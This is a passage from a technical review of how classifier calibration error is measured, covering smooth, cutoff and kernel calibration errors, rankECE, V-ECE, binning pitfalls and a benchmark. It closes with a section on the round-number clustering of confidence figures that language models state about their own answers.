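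| Trades that change by at most 0.01 when Z changes by 0.01 | Smooth calibration error | 0.017 | 0.04 |
| One full ticket, always bought or always sold, within one interval of Z | Cutoff calibration error | 0.234 | 0.1 |
| Any trade of up to one ticket | True L1 error | 0.465 | 0.2 |

For the 1,000 answers, the best unrestricted strategy sells a ticket at 0.52 and buys one at 0.58, for profits of 0.234 and 0.231 per answer, averaged over all the answers. Under the smooth error, the gambler can't switch from selling to buying between prices this close together. The best she can do is sell one ticket at 0.52 and 0.94 of a ticket at 0.58, which leaves a profit of 0.234 − 0.94 × 0.231 = 0.017. The 1,000 answers are more than twice as badly calibrated as the timid forecaster's predictions by the L1 error, but less than half as badly calibrated by the smooth error.

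For ECE, the gambler must be able to buy in some bins and sell in others. Futami and Ishida restrict the gambler to trading in only one bin, which gives the largest contribution of any single bin. For the 100 rain forecasts in three bins, that is 0.03, compared with an ECE of 0.06. They also multiply w(Z) by a function of the input that picks out a group, which turns the formula into a measure of multicalibration.

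The size of W also determines how easy the measure is to estimate. The analyst looks for the strategy with the highest profit on the test set. If she may choose any strategy and every prediction is different, she can buy wherever the event happened and sell wherever it didn't, so her profit is the average of |Y − Z| even for a perfectly calibrated model. A smooth strategy must make nearly the same trade for neighboring predictions, so gains and losses due to chance mostly cancel. The error in estimating the smooth calibration error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any distribution.

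### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues ask what a calibration score should approximate in the first place. They propose the distance from calibration, the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

distance = smallest value of E[|g(X) − f(X)|] over all perfectly calibrated models g

Here f(X) is the model's prediction for the input X. The distance is at most 0.03 for the 1,000 answers, because a model that always predicted 0.55 would be calibrated and would differ from the original by 0.03 on every answer.

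Their main argument is that a tiny change in a model should not cause a large change in its score. The L1 error changes a lot when a forecaster who always says 0.75 switches to 0.74 before the event and 0.76 otherwise. ECE can jump too. In their example, an event never happens in one half of the cases and always happens in the other, so a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the model instead predicts slightly less than 0.5 for the first half and slightly more for the second, its ECE is about 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins and about 0.5 with an even number.

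The distance from calibration depends on the inputs as well as on the pairs of Z and Y, so an analyst who has only the pairs cannot calculate it exactly. The smooth calibration error gives a range for the distance, because this error is at most twice the distance and at least the square of the distance divided by 8. A smooth calibration error of 0.02 therefore shows only that the distance is between 0.01 and 0.4. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure based only on predictions and outcomes must have a quadratic gap like this one.

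They also give two alternatives that are simple to compute. Interval calibration error is a binned score with random bin widths and a random starting point, plus the average bin width. It is never below the distance from calibration. For those who keep ordinary ECE, they recommend shifting all the bin edges by one random amount and adding the average bin width. With 15 bins, that width is 0.067, which is more than the entire ECE of many recalibrated models.

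Kernel calibration error is the other alternative. Its test functions come from a kernel k, which measures the similarity of two predictions. The best strategy then has an exact formula, so the analyst doesn't need to search for it:

squared kernel calibration error = E[(Y − Z)(Y′ − Z′) k(Z, Z′)]

where (Z, Y) and (Z′, Y′) are two independent cases. Errors in the same direction at similar predictions raise the score, and errors in opposite directions at similar predictions lower it. The choice of kernel matters. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the Laplace kernel, exp(−|Z − Z′|), gives a score that is small exactly when the distance from calibration is small, while the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(Z − Z′)²), does not. For the 1,000 answers, the Laplace score is 0.079 and the Gaussian score is 0.020. The Gaussian kernel is almost flat for predictions that are close together, so it treats 0.52 and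 0.58 as nearly identical and lets their errors cancel.

### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues' cutoff calibration error is at most the L1 error and at least the square of the distance from calibration divided by 9. Unlike the smooth error, it allows abrupt changes at a threshold, which is where a doctor or an airline changes a decision.

It is also possible to estimate without assumptions. With probability 1 − δ, the value on a test set differs from the true value by at most

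(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n

For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this is 0.22, too large to be useful. The actual noise is far smaller. For a calibrated model with predictions near 0.8, the sample value (the Kuiper statistic) would average about 0.006.

The bound still allows a guarantee that is impossible for the L1 error. An analyst can train any model on half of the data and measure its cutoff error on the other half. She keeps the model if the measured error is low enough and otherwise predicts the overall frequency for every case. The result has a low cutoff error with high probability, whatever the distribution and the type of model. Isotonic regression also has such a guarantee, with a bound that shrinks as 1/√n. Platt scaling has none because its S-shaped curve can't fit every calibration curve, and Rossellini and colleagues construct a case in which it leaves the model miscalibrated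 even with unlimited data.

### Checking a score and relying on it

The L1 error limits what anyone can lose by acting on the predictions, but no one can estimate it without assumptions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* proves that this conflict is unavoidable for users who take the predictions at face value, because no measure can both limit the regret of all of them and shrink to zero on growing samples from a calibrated model. Regret is what a user could have gained by acting differently at some predictions.

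The proof uses a user who reports a number a and receives a payoff of 1 − (a − Y)². The predictions are calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so the user does best by reporting them unchanged and has no regret. But any sample can itself be treated as a population, in which each prediction occurs once and therefore determines its outcome. In that population, replacing each prediction with its outcome would raise the user's average payoff by about 0.24. A measure that is an upper bound on regret in every population must therefore be at least that high on such samples, however large they are.

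Researchers differ in which guarantee they give up. Błasiok and colleagues give up the guarantee for decisions, arguing that requiring a small L1 error from a model with continuous output may be unnecessary or even impossible. As a result, a model very close to calibration can still mislead users, as the forecasts of 0.74 and 0.76 mislead a user with a threshold of 0.75.

Rossellini and colleagues keep a guarantee but compare the user only with monotone rules, in which a higher prediction never makes action less likely. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* objects that this restriction is arbitrary and rests on assumptions about the model that are hard to verify. It also argues that the restriction misses systematic overconfidence and underconfidence. The second claim is too strong, because the timid forecaster is systematically underconfident and her cutoff error is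 0.1.

The objection is stronger for gaps that change sign many times. In the example where the gap flips between +0.2 and −0.2 through 100 cycles, a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses about 0.033 compared with the best possible rule, even though the cutoff error is only 0.001. In the objectors' simulations, the cutoff error also stopped tracking regret when the best correction was not monotone. This matters only if someone could find and use a rule that switches 100 times, and Rossellini and colleagues would say that no one could.

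*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* instead proposes changing how the user acts, by rounding each prediction to a grid and treating the rounded number as the probability. The user can do this herself, and it requires no assumption about the model. If she rounds 0.74 and 0.76 down to 0.7, she never acts at a threshold of 0.75. This halves her average loss from 0.375 to 0.1875, the lowest that any rule based on the rounded forecast can achieve.

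Binned scores can also bound the regret of a user who acts on rounded predictions. If she rounds her predictions to the lower edges of the bins, her regret is at most twice the L1 calibration error of the rounded predictions, for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. The bound doesn't cover a user who acts on the unrounded predictions.

The paper's measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), refines this idea. It rounds each prediction at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. On a grid of quarters, for example, 0.74 becomes 0.75 with probability 96% and 0.5 otherwise. The analyst tries grids of 2, 4, 8 and more steps and chooses the one whose step width best matches the measured loss. A user who rounds in the same way has regret of at most four times the SCDL. The estimate is accurate because any one decision has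 a single threshold. Chance errors in a bin matter only if they move its frequency across that threshold, which happens mainly in the few bins nearby.

The table compares the measures by how quickly their value on a sample falls toward zero when the model is perfectly calibrated. The last column ignores unknown constants:

| Measure | Whose decisions it protects | Rate for n cases | Cases needed to reach 0.05 |
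|---|---|---|---|
| True L1 error | Anyone who takes the predictions at face value | Does not fall | No number is enough |
| Smooth calibration error | No one | n^(−1/2) | 400 |
| Cutoff calibration error | Anyone, compared with monotone rules | n^(−1/2) | 400 |
| Square root of the smooth error | Anyone who suitably coarsens the predictions | n^(−1/4) | 160,000 |
| Twice the binned L1 error, with n^(1/3) bins | Anyone who rounds | n^(−1/3) | 8,000 |
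| SCDL | Anyone who rounds | n^(−1/2) × log n | 46,000 |

No measure that protects everyone who rounds can have a rate better than n^(−1/2), so SCDL is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. Because of that factor, SCDL would beat the binned score only above about 20 million cases if the constants were equal. In the paper's experiments, however, SCDL varied less between samples than the other measures in most settings.

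### Many classes

Rounding works well for a single probability, but with many classes the number of possible rounded vectors becomes enormous. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, keep the bins but combine their errors differently. For each bin and class, they multiply the size of the gap by the bin's share of the cases, then raise these products to a power p, add them and take the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the ordinary sum of the errors, and as p grows it approaches the largest product.

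A measure that leaves out each bin's share of cases, as the maximum calibration error does, is impossible to check, because the worst bin may be so rare that no test set contains a case from it. If the share is included and p is above 1, the number of cases needed to recalibrate a model no longer grows exponentially with the number of classes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100 cases when only the largest product of share and error counts, 40,000 when p = 2 and 16 million when p = 1.5.

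The saving comes from giving little weight to errors spread over many bins. Suppose 1,000 bins each hold 0.1% of the cases and one class has a gap of 0.2 in all of them. The ordinary sum for that class is 0.2, but the measure with p = 2 is 0.006, and the largest product of a bin's share and its gap is 0.0002.

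## Estimating calibration error without bins

Two estimators from 2026 don't use bins, so there is no number of bins to choose. rankECE compares each prediction with its neighbor in the sorted list. V-ECE recalibrates the model on part of the test set and measures the improvement on the rest. Both estimate the true calibration error, and neither exceeds it on average. But no estimator can be accurate for every distribution, and both can greatly underestimate the true error.

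### Multiplying neighboring residuals

The residual of a case is Y − Z, the outcome minus the prediction. At a given prediction, the average residual is the calibration gap r(Z), but the average squared residual is larger than r(Z)² because it also includes the variance of the outcome. If a model predicts 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, the gap is zero but the average squared residual is 0.16.

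This randomness drops out if the same prediction occurs twice, with independent outcomes Y and Y′. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

E[(Y − Z)(Y′ − Z) | Z] = r(Z) × r(Z) = r(Z)²

Averaged over all predictions, this is exactly the squared L2 error. A model with continuous output almost never repeats a prediction, so Chatterjee and Barber use the nearest substitute. They sort the n cases by predicted probability, multiply each residual by the next one in the list, add the products and divide by n:

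rankECE = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Y₍ᵢ₎ − Z₍ᵢ₎) × (Y₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − Z₍ᵢ₊₁₎), for i from 1 to n − 1

Here (i) marks the case with the i-th lowest prediction. In the ACE example with twelve pictures, the six with the lowest probabilities for "cat" show no cats, so their residuals run from −0.01 to −0.20. The next four are cats, with residuals of 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. The last two residuals are −0.90 and 0.05. The largest product of neighboring residuals is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the most negative is 0.15 × (−0.90) = −0.135. The eleven products add up to 0.223, and dividing by twelve gives a rankECE of 0.019.

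The 1,000 answers with confidences of 0.52 and 0.58 contain many ties. Chatterjee and Barber order tied cases at random, which has the same effect as adding a tiny random shift to each prediction. The wrong answers have residuals of −0.52 and the right ones +0.42:

| Neighboring pair | Pairs | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.52 | 449 | 0.2704 | 121.41 |
| One at 0.52, one at 0.58 | 1 | −0.2184 | −0.22 |
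| Both at 0.58 | 549 | 0.1764 | 96.84 |

The sum is 218.03, so rankECE is 0.2180. The true squared L2 error is 0.2187, and ten equal-width bins give 0.000009.

The order of tied cases must not depend on their outcomes. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 0.5 chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on 50 of them, and the data file lists the dry days first. A program that keeps this order would report a rankECE of 0.24, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Ordering the tied cases randomly gives about 0 on average.

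rankECE is closely related to the debiased binned score, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the squared gap in each bin. If a bin holds just two cases with the same prediction, the debiased squared gap works out to exactly the product of their residuals. rankECE therefore resembles a debiased score with two cases per bin, except that it uses every neighboring pair, so most cases appear in two products.

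### How far rankECE can fall short

On average over test sets, rankECE is at least zero and at most the squared L2 error, though a single estimate can be negative. The upper limit holds because averaging over the outcomes turns each product of residuals into a product of gaps, and the product of two numbers never exceeds the mean of their squares. For the lower limit, Chatterjee and Barber show that, given the cases just outside a neighboring pair, the pair behaves like two independent draws from the interval between those cases. Its expected product is therefore the square of the mean gap in that interval. Opposite gaps can still cancel, but only over intervals that contain two cases. With at least four cases, the average is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated.

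The shortfall depends on the total variation V of the gap:

squared L2 error − average rankECE ≤ (V + 1) / n

If the calibration curve never falls, V is at most 2, and the shortfall with 10,000 cases is at most 0.0003. The bound is also useful for curves that oscillate moderately. In Chatterjee and Barber's example, the gap flips between +0.2 and −0.2 through 100 full cycles, so V is at most 80 and the true squared error is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, the average rankECE is therefore at least 0.032, while the binned error with ten bins is at most 0.004.

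rankECE fails when the gap changes sign faster than the test set can show. With 100 cases and 1,000 cycles, its average is at most 0.0002. In the fixed world, where every prediction has a predetermined outcome, neighboring gaps are unrelated and rankECE averages about zero, although the true squared error is close to 0.25.

### The scatter of a single estimate

Using such small groups makes rankECE noisy. For a perfectly calibrated model, its standard deviation is about √(E[Z²(1 − Z)²] / n). With 10,000 predictions near 0.8, this is 0.0016, compared with 0.00009 for the debiased binned score with 15 bins and 0.00023 with 100. The square of an L2 error of 0.02 is 0.0004, which is more than four standard deviations of the debiased score with 15 bins but only a quarter of a standard deviation of rankECE. rankECE would need about 640,000 predictions to put the same error two standard deviations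 above zero. The debiased score with a few bins is therefore much more precise when the gap changes slowly. rankECE is better when the gap is large and changes too quickly for the bins to capture.

Chatterjee and Barber's experiments show the advantage in bias but not this drawback. They simulated nine calibration curves, including a straight line, ten spikes in alternating directions and a wave that oscillates faster as the prediction rises. They compared rankECE with binned scores under four rules for the number of bins, averaging each over 100 samples. rankECE was consistently closer to the true error, and its average converged quickly even for the fast wave. They found the same for their four review classifiers, on samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews from Amazon and from Yelp.

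Averages over 100 samples remove most of the scatter that an analyst with one test set would face. The binned scores in the comparison were all plug-in estimates, none of them debiased. For the review classifiers, a debiased binned estimate stood in for the true error. The experiments are good evidence that rankECE has little bias, but they don't show that it is usually closer to the true error on a single test set.

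### Testing for perfect calibration and limiting losses

The standard deviation also gives a simple test. For a perfectly calibrated model and a large test set,

√n × rankECE / √(average of Z²(1 − Z)²)

approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. It is 28 for the 1,000 answers and about 0.5 for the twelve pictures. In simulations, the test kept its false alarms near 5% and detected miscalibration about as often as the stronger of two tests based on kernel calibration error. It was far faster, taking 0.025 milliseconds for 500 cases against 60 for the kernel test, which needs resampling to find its threshold.

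A low rankECE also limits the loss of someone who acts when the prediction passes a threshold. Rossellini and colleagues compare such a user with the best monotone rule. Chatterjee and Barber allow rules that may change direction, as long as they consist of at most M monotone pieces. The extra loss is then at most

√(average rankECE + 8(M + 1) / n)

With one monotone piece and 10,000 cases, a rankECE of zero still allows a loss of up to 0.04. With 200 pieces the limit rises to 0.4, so a rankECE of zero doesn't rule out a large loss for users who could exploit a rapidly alternating gap.

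### Measuring the gain from recalibration

V-ECE uses a different property of the calibration error. Recalibrating the timid forecaster lowers her Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09, and the difference, 0.04, is her squared L2 error. More generally, let g be any function that replaces a prediction Z with a new one, and let q(Z) be the true frequency of the event at Z. Then

Brier score of Z − Brier score of g(Z) = E[r(Z)²] − E[(g(Z) − q(Z))²]

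The gain from recalibrating with any function g is a lower bound on the squared calibration error, and equals it only when g is the calibration curve.

The bound holds on average only if g is fitted on different cases from those used to measure the gain. Suppose that a calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.80 and that 76 happen to be right. Recalibrating on these answers changes 0.80 to 0.76, which lowers their Brier score by 0.0016. On new answers, 80% of which are right, the same change raises the Brier score by 0.0016 on average. The true calibration error is zero, so the gain on the fitted answers overestimates it and the average gain on new answers underestimates it.

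Berta and colleagues therefore use cross-validation:

1. Divide the test set at random into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration method to four parts, using only the predictions and outcomes.
3. Measure the gain on the remaining part.
4. Repeat until each part has served once for measurement, and average the gains.

The V stands for "variational", meaning that the quantity is defined as the best value over a set of functions. On average, every recalibration method gives a lower bound on the calibration error, so a better method gives a tighter bound. Recalibration also works on whole vectors of class probabilities, so the procedure extends to full-vector calibration, where bins are impractical.

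### Why the L1 version needs only the sign of the gap

The Brier score leads to the squared error, and the log-loss, another common score, leads to a calibration error based on relative entropy. Berta and colleagues prove that no single score of this kind gives the L1 error. Their solution is a score that changes with the original prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate reduces to

V-ECE (L1) = (1/n) × Σᵢ sign(g(Zᵢ) − Zᵢ) × (Yᵢ − Zᵢ)

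where g is the recalibration fitted without case i. In terms of the betting strategies that define many calibration measures, g advises the gambler to buy a ticket when it considers the price Z too low and to sell when it considers the price too high. V-ECE is her average profit on cases that g has not seen. The true L1 error is the average profit of the best possible strategy, so no learned strategy can beat it on average.

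The size of the recalibration does not matter, only its direction. Suppose that the model predicts 0.80 when the true frequency is 0.70, so the squared error is 0.01 and the L1 error is 0.10:

| Recalibrated prediction | Average estimate of the squared error | Average estimate of the L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| 0.79 | 0.0019 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.81 | −0.0021 | −0.10 |

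The squared estimate is exact only if the recalibration finds the true frequency, but the L1 estimate is exact whenever the recalibration moves the prediction in the right direction. If it moves the prediction in the wrong direction, the L1 estimate is off by twice the gap between the prediction and the true frequency. Such mistakes are most likely where the gap is small, so they have little effect on the estimate there.

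The wrong recalibration method can still ruin the estimate. For the 1,000 answers, whose true L1 error is 0.465, three common methods give very different results:

| Method | New value for 0.52 | New value for 0.58 | V-ECE (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 1 | 0.465 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.62 | 0.87 | −0.003 |
| Histogram binning, ten equal-width bins | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.465 |

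Histogram binning replaces both confidences with the average accuracy of their shared bin, which moves each in the wrong direction. Temperature scaling raises both, but only 0.58 should be raised. Each result is a valid lower bound, but two of them would suggest that there is no miscalibration.

The default method in V-ECE is more flexible. It applies temperature scaling and then trains up to 100 small boosted decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration. Berta and colleagues chose it by comparing recalibration methods on real classifiers and ranking them by the size of their estimates, since the estimates are lower bounds and larger ones are tighter. This method had the best average rank for all five errors they measured, but the methods differed little on the L1 error for two classes. An analyst should fix the method in advance, because picking the largest of several estimates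 on the same test set would bring back an upward bias.

Estimates below zero are common for well-calibrated models. Berta and colleagues replace a negative result with zero after averaging over the five parts, which always brings that estimate closer to the truth. Clipping weakens the guarantee, though, because the clipped estimates can average more than a very small true error. For a calibrated model with 10,000 predictions near 0.8, the unclipped L1 estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the clipped one averages about 0.0016. The ordinary ECE with 15 bins would average 0.012.

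### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

A calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A prediction is overconfident if the favored class is less likely than predicted, and underconfident if that class is more likely. For two classes, V-ECE can split the L1 error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The improvement from recalibration counts toward overconfidence where recalibration lowers the favored class's probability, and toward underconfidence where recalibration raises that probability.

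The true overconfidence and underconfidence add up to the true L1 error, and the estimate of each is on average no higher than its true value. The timid forecaster has an underconfidence of 0.2 and no overconfidence. The 1,000 answers have an overconfidence of 0.234, from the answers at 0.52, and an underconfidence of 0.231, from those at 0.58. The difference between the two, 0.003, is the size of the mean gap.

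Berta and colleagues tested the division of calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence on simulated models that had one or both. V-ECE attributed the error correctly in each case, and the totals were slightly below the true error, as expected of a lower bound. With more than two classes, the division applies only to the probability of the top class.

### Smoothing instead of binning

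Kernel estimators are another way to avoid bins. They give every prediction some influence on its surroundings, which fades with distance. Smooth ECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, works as follows. Each residual Y − Z is spread out around its prediction Z in the shape of a normal curve of width σ, and any part that would fall outside the range from 0 to 1 folds back into it. The score is the total area between the resulting average curve and zero:

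smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) × Σᵢ K_σ(t, Zᵢ) × (Yᵢ − Zᵢ)| dt

K_σ(t, Zᵢ) is the height at t of the curve around Zᵢ. Positive and negative residuals cancel where their curves overlap, so increasing the width σ lowers the score. The method uses a simple search to find the σ that equals the resulting score. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, another score with the same name smooths the outcomes instead of the residuals and uses a fixed width of 0.01.

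For the 1,000 answers, smooth ECE is about 0.105, compared with a true L1 error of 0.465. The confidences are only 0.06 apart, and the smoothing curves around them are 0.105 wide. For the timid forecaster, whose predictions are 0.4 apart, smooth ECE is about 0.16 and the true L1 error is 0.2. Smooth ECE is meant to track the distance from calibration, which is small for the 1,000 answers, so the low value isn't a defect. But it would mislead an analyst who reads it as an estimate of the L1 error.

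Other kernel estimators leave the width to the analyst. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. With n cases and kernel width σ, the average error of the estimate is on the order of 1/√(nσ), so halving the width requires twice as many cases for the same precision. The paper compares choosing σ to choosing the width in ordinary kernel regression, which involves the same trade-off as choosing bin width. KDE-ECE estimates the frequency at each prediction from the outcomes of all the other cases, weighted by closeness, and then averages the distances between these estimates and the predictions. It works for any number of classes.

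Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, offer a way to choose such settings. They treat pairs of cases as data in a regression problem, so an analyst can compare estimators of the squared calibration error by their mean squared error on held-out data. This works even for full-vector calibration. They recommend separate data for fitting the estimators, choosing among them and reporting the result, as for any other trained model.

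### A benchmark with known true errors

To test estimators against known true errors, Berta and colleagues built an artificial calibration curve for each of 344 real classifiers. The classifiers came from eight kinds of model, such as random forests and neural networks, each applied to 22 tabular data sets with two classes and 21 with 3 to 26 classes. This gave 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers.

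For each classifier, they trained a separate TabICLv2 model to predict the real outcome from the classifier's probabilities alone, using 8,000 to 10,000 cases outside the test set. They then treated its output as the true frequency at each test prediction and drew new outcomes at random with those frequencies, so the true calibration error of this artificial test set can be calculated exactly. They drew the outcomes three times, which gave 528 binary and 504 many-class test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases. The median true L1 error was 0.012 for the binary classifiers and 0.057, summed over classes, for the many-class classifiers.

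They compared 17 binary estimators, including binned, debiased and kernel scores and eight versions of V-ECE with different recalibration methods. On each test set, they divided each estimator's absolute error by the largest error of any estimator. The average of this ratio would be 0 for an estimator that was always exact and 1 for one that was always the worst.

For the binary L1 error, the most accurate estimator was V-ECE with beta calibration, a three-parameter recalibration method. It was slightly but significantly more accurate than the default V-ECE. The default was statistically tied with two other versions of V-ECE and with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-count bins, and it was significantly more accurate than the remaining 11 estimators. Equal-count ECE is much faster than the default V-ECE, taking a fraction of a millisecond per 1,000 cases instead of about 1.6 seconds.

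The estimators differed more in the direction of their errors. Most of those that fit their calibration curve to the evaluation data overestimated the L1 error on 69 to 98% of the test sets, while the V-ECE versions did so on 13 to 34%. Two scores with similar accuracy can therefore err in opposite directions. For example, V-ECE is usually too low and equal-count ECE is usually too high, although cancellation within bins can make the ECE too low as well.

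For the binary squared error, the default V-ECE was the most accurate estimator. It was tied with one other version and significantly better than the other 14 estimators, including the debiased score with 15 equal-width bins. Its advantage over the debiased score is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives different figures in which the two are tied.

With many classes, the default V-ECE was significantly better than the four other estimators for all three errors tested, and it overestimated on 5 to 10% of the test sets. KDE-ECE, the only one of the four that is not a version of V-ECE, overestimated on 99% of them. When Berta and colleagues kept KDE-ECE's kernel regression but measured the gain as in V-ECE, the overestimation disappeared. However, the typical estimate was then half of the true L1 error.

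The most accurate estimates were still well below the truth in many cases. These are the median ratios of the default V-ECE to the true error:

| Error | Two classes | Many classes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| L2 (distance, not squared) | n/a | 0.71 |
| Squared | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The theory predicts the gap between the L1 and squared rows, because the squared estimate is too low by the full squared error of the recalibration. A low V-ECE for the squared error is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. The benchmark did not include rankECE, which would have had a standard deviation of about 0.003 on 3,000 evenly spread predictions, by the formula for its scatter. A uniform gap of 0.012, equal to the median L1 error, has a square of only 0.00014, well below that standard deviation, so rankECE would have been of little use for most of the binary classifiers.

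### Ranking models

Developers often use a calibration score only to choose among models, and an estimate with a large bias can still rank them correctly. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each data set by estimated error and by true error, then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders.

| Error | Default V-ECE | Best alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Binary L1 | 0.62 | 0.73 (smooth ECE), 0.72 (ECE with isotonic regression) |
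| Binary squared | 0.63 | 0.66 (ECE with isotonic regression) |
| Three many-class errors | 0.82, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.73, 0.72, 0.64 |

For the binary L1 error, the estimators fitted to the evaluation data ranked models significantly better than V-ECE. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all models does not change their order. This holds only if the models' scores are similarly noisy, and the noise in a score depends on the model's confidence. The small difference for the binary squared error could easily be due to chance. With many classes, V-ECE had the highest correlation for all three errors, but with only 21 data sets, its lead over the next-best estimator was significant for only one of the three errors.

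In this benchmark, smooth ECE estimates the binary L1 error poorly but ranks models by that error better than any other score. The best score for choosing a model is therefore not necessarily the best one for reporting how miscalibrated it is.

Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on TabICLv2, whose estimation noise may make the artificial calibration curves rougher than real ones and harder to recover. The patterns of miscalibration may also differ for other kinds of model and data, such as image classifiers. Many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, so the binary results mostly describe small errors, where every estimator is least accurate. The significance tests are only indicative, because several classifiers share each data set and so are not independent.

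## Scoring the stated confidence of language models

rankECE and V-ECE suit models that give nearly every case its own probability. Researchers can also ask a language model to write down how sure it is of each answer, usually as a number from 0 to 100, which works even if the developer keeps the model's internal probabilities secret. These stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. The repetition makes the calibration gap at those numbers easy to measure, but it also causes trouble for scores that sort and group the answers.

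### Clustering on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, put 3,136 questions to six models. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The models gave an answer and a whole number, where 0 meant no confidence and 100 absolute certainty. These are averages over the three sets:

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Share of the top three values | Distinct values used | ECE |
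|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 21 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 28 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 19 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 24 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 15 | 0.17 |

A single confidence value can account for almost all of a model's ECE. Gemini's answers with a stated confidence of 100 contribute 0.68 × 0.21, or about 0.14, to its ECE of 0.15.

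The scale in the prompt also affects the score. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead, the ECE of all six models fell, for example from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2, while accuracy barely changed. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ECE doubled to 0.16. The models kept giving numbers near the top, and the researchers rescaled each answer to between 0 and 1, so a stated 90 counted as 0.75. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, most answers were multiples of five.

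A calibration score for stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt, so it describes a model and a prompt together. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in several formats. On the 0 to 100 scale, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. The rank correlation between these numbers and a choice among five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea", was 0.13. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that asking o3 to explain its confidence cut its calibration error on GSM8K from 24% to 9%, although o3 did not give the explanation.

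### Round numbers on the edges of bins

Ten equal-width bins have edges at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, where many stated confidences fall. Suppose a model gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 95% of them, and gives another 500 a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 90%. If 0.90 goes in the bin from 0.9 to 1, the two gaps cancel and the ECE is 0. If it goes in the bin below, the ECE is 0.05.

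The number of bins matters for the same reason. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang write that the difference between 10 and 20 bins is up to about 13%, but their table gives an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins and 0.102 with 20, a rise of 24%. With 20 bins, nearly every multiple of five can have its own bin if each bin includes its upper edge. Some of the rise is probably error that cancels in the wider bins, and some may be noise.

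Ten equal-count bins gave 0.051 for the same answers. Splitting a bin can't lower a score, so equal-count bins can score lower than equal-width bins only if they combine answers from different equal-width bins whose gaps have opposite signs. The lower figure therefore comes from more cancellation and is not a better estimate of GPT-5.2's calibration error. Dai and Wang recommend looking at the distribution of confidences before interpreting any calibration score, and reporting a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

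### Tied values in equal-count bins

Equal-count binning sorts answers by confidence, but this leaves the order of tied answers undetermined. If 900 answers all have a confidence of 0.9, nine bins of 100 split them arbitrarily. Because the predictions in all nine bins are identical, the split adds noise without revealing any difference in the calibration gap at 0.9.

Suppose that the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.9. By the noise formula for absolute gaps, the typical score is

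one group of 900: √(2 × 0.09 / (π × 900)) ≈ 0.008

nine groups of 100: √(2 × 0.09 / (π × 100)) ≈ 0.024

The arbitrary split triples the score of a calibrated model. The RMS score triples as well, from 0.01 to 0.03.

These figures assume a random order. If 90 of the 900 answers are wrong and each bin gets ten of them, the score is 0. If the file lists the wrong answers first and the program preserves that order, the first bin has 90 wrong answers and a gap of −0.8, the other eight have gaps of +0.1, and the score is 0.178. Sorting the file by subject can have a similar but milder effect, because the bins then partly measure differences between subjects.

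Forming one group for each distinct confidence value fixes this. Errors at different confidences then cannot cancel, and the order of examples in the file does not affect the score. For a model that uses 15 to 28 values, this is as simple as using bins.

However, the groups no longer have equal sizes, and the observed frequency for a value that the model used only three times is almost meaningless. The noise also depends on how many values the model uses. Over 1,000 answers, a calibrated model would score about 0.043 by chance if it spread them evenly over the 21 multiples of five, but about 0.008 if it gave them all a confidence of 0.9. An analyst can merge rare values with their neighbors, but errors can then cancel within the merged groups. The method also fails if the analyst averages stated confidence over several samples, because the averages take many more values.

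### How benchmark programs calculate the score

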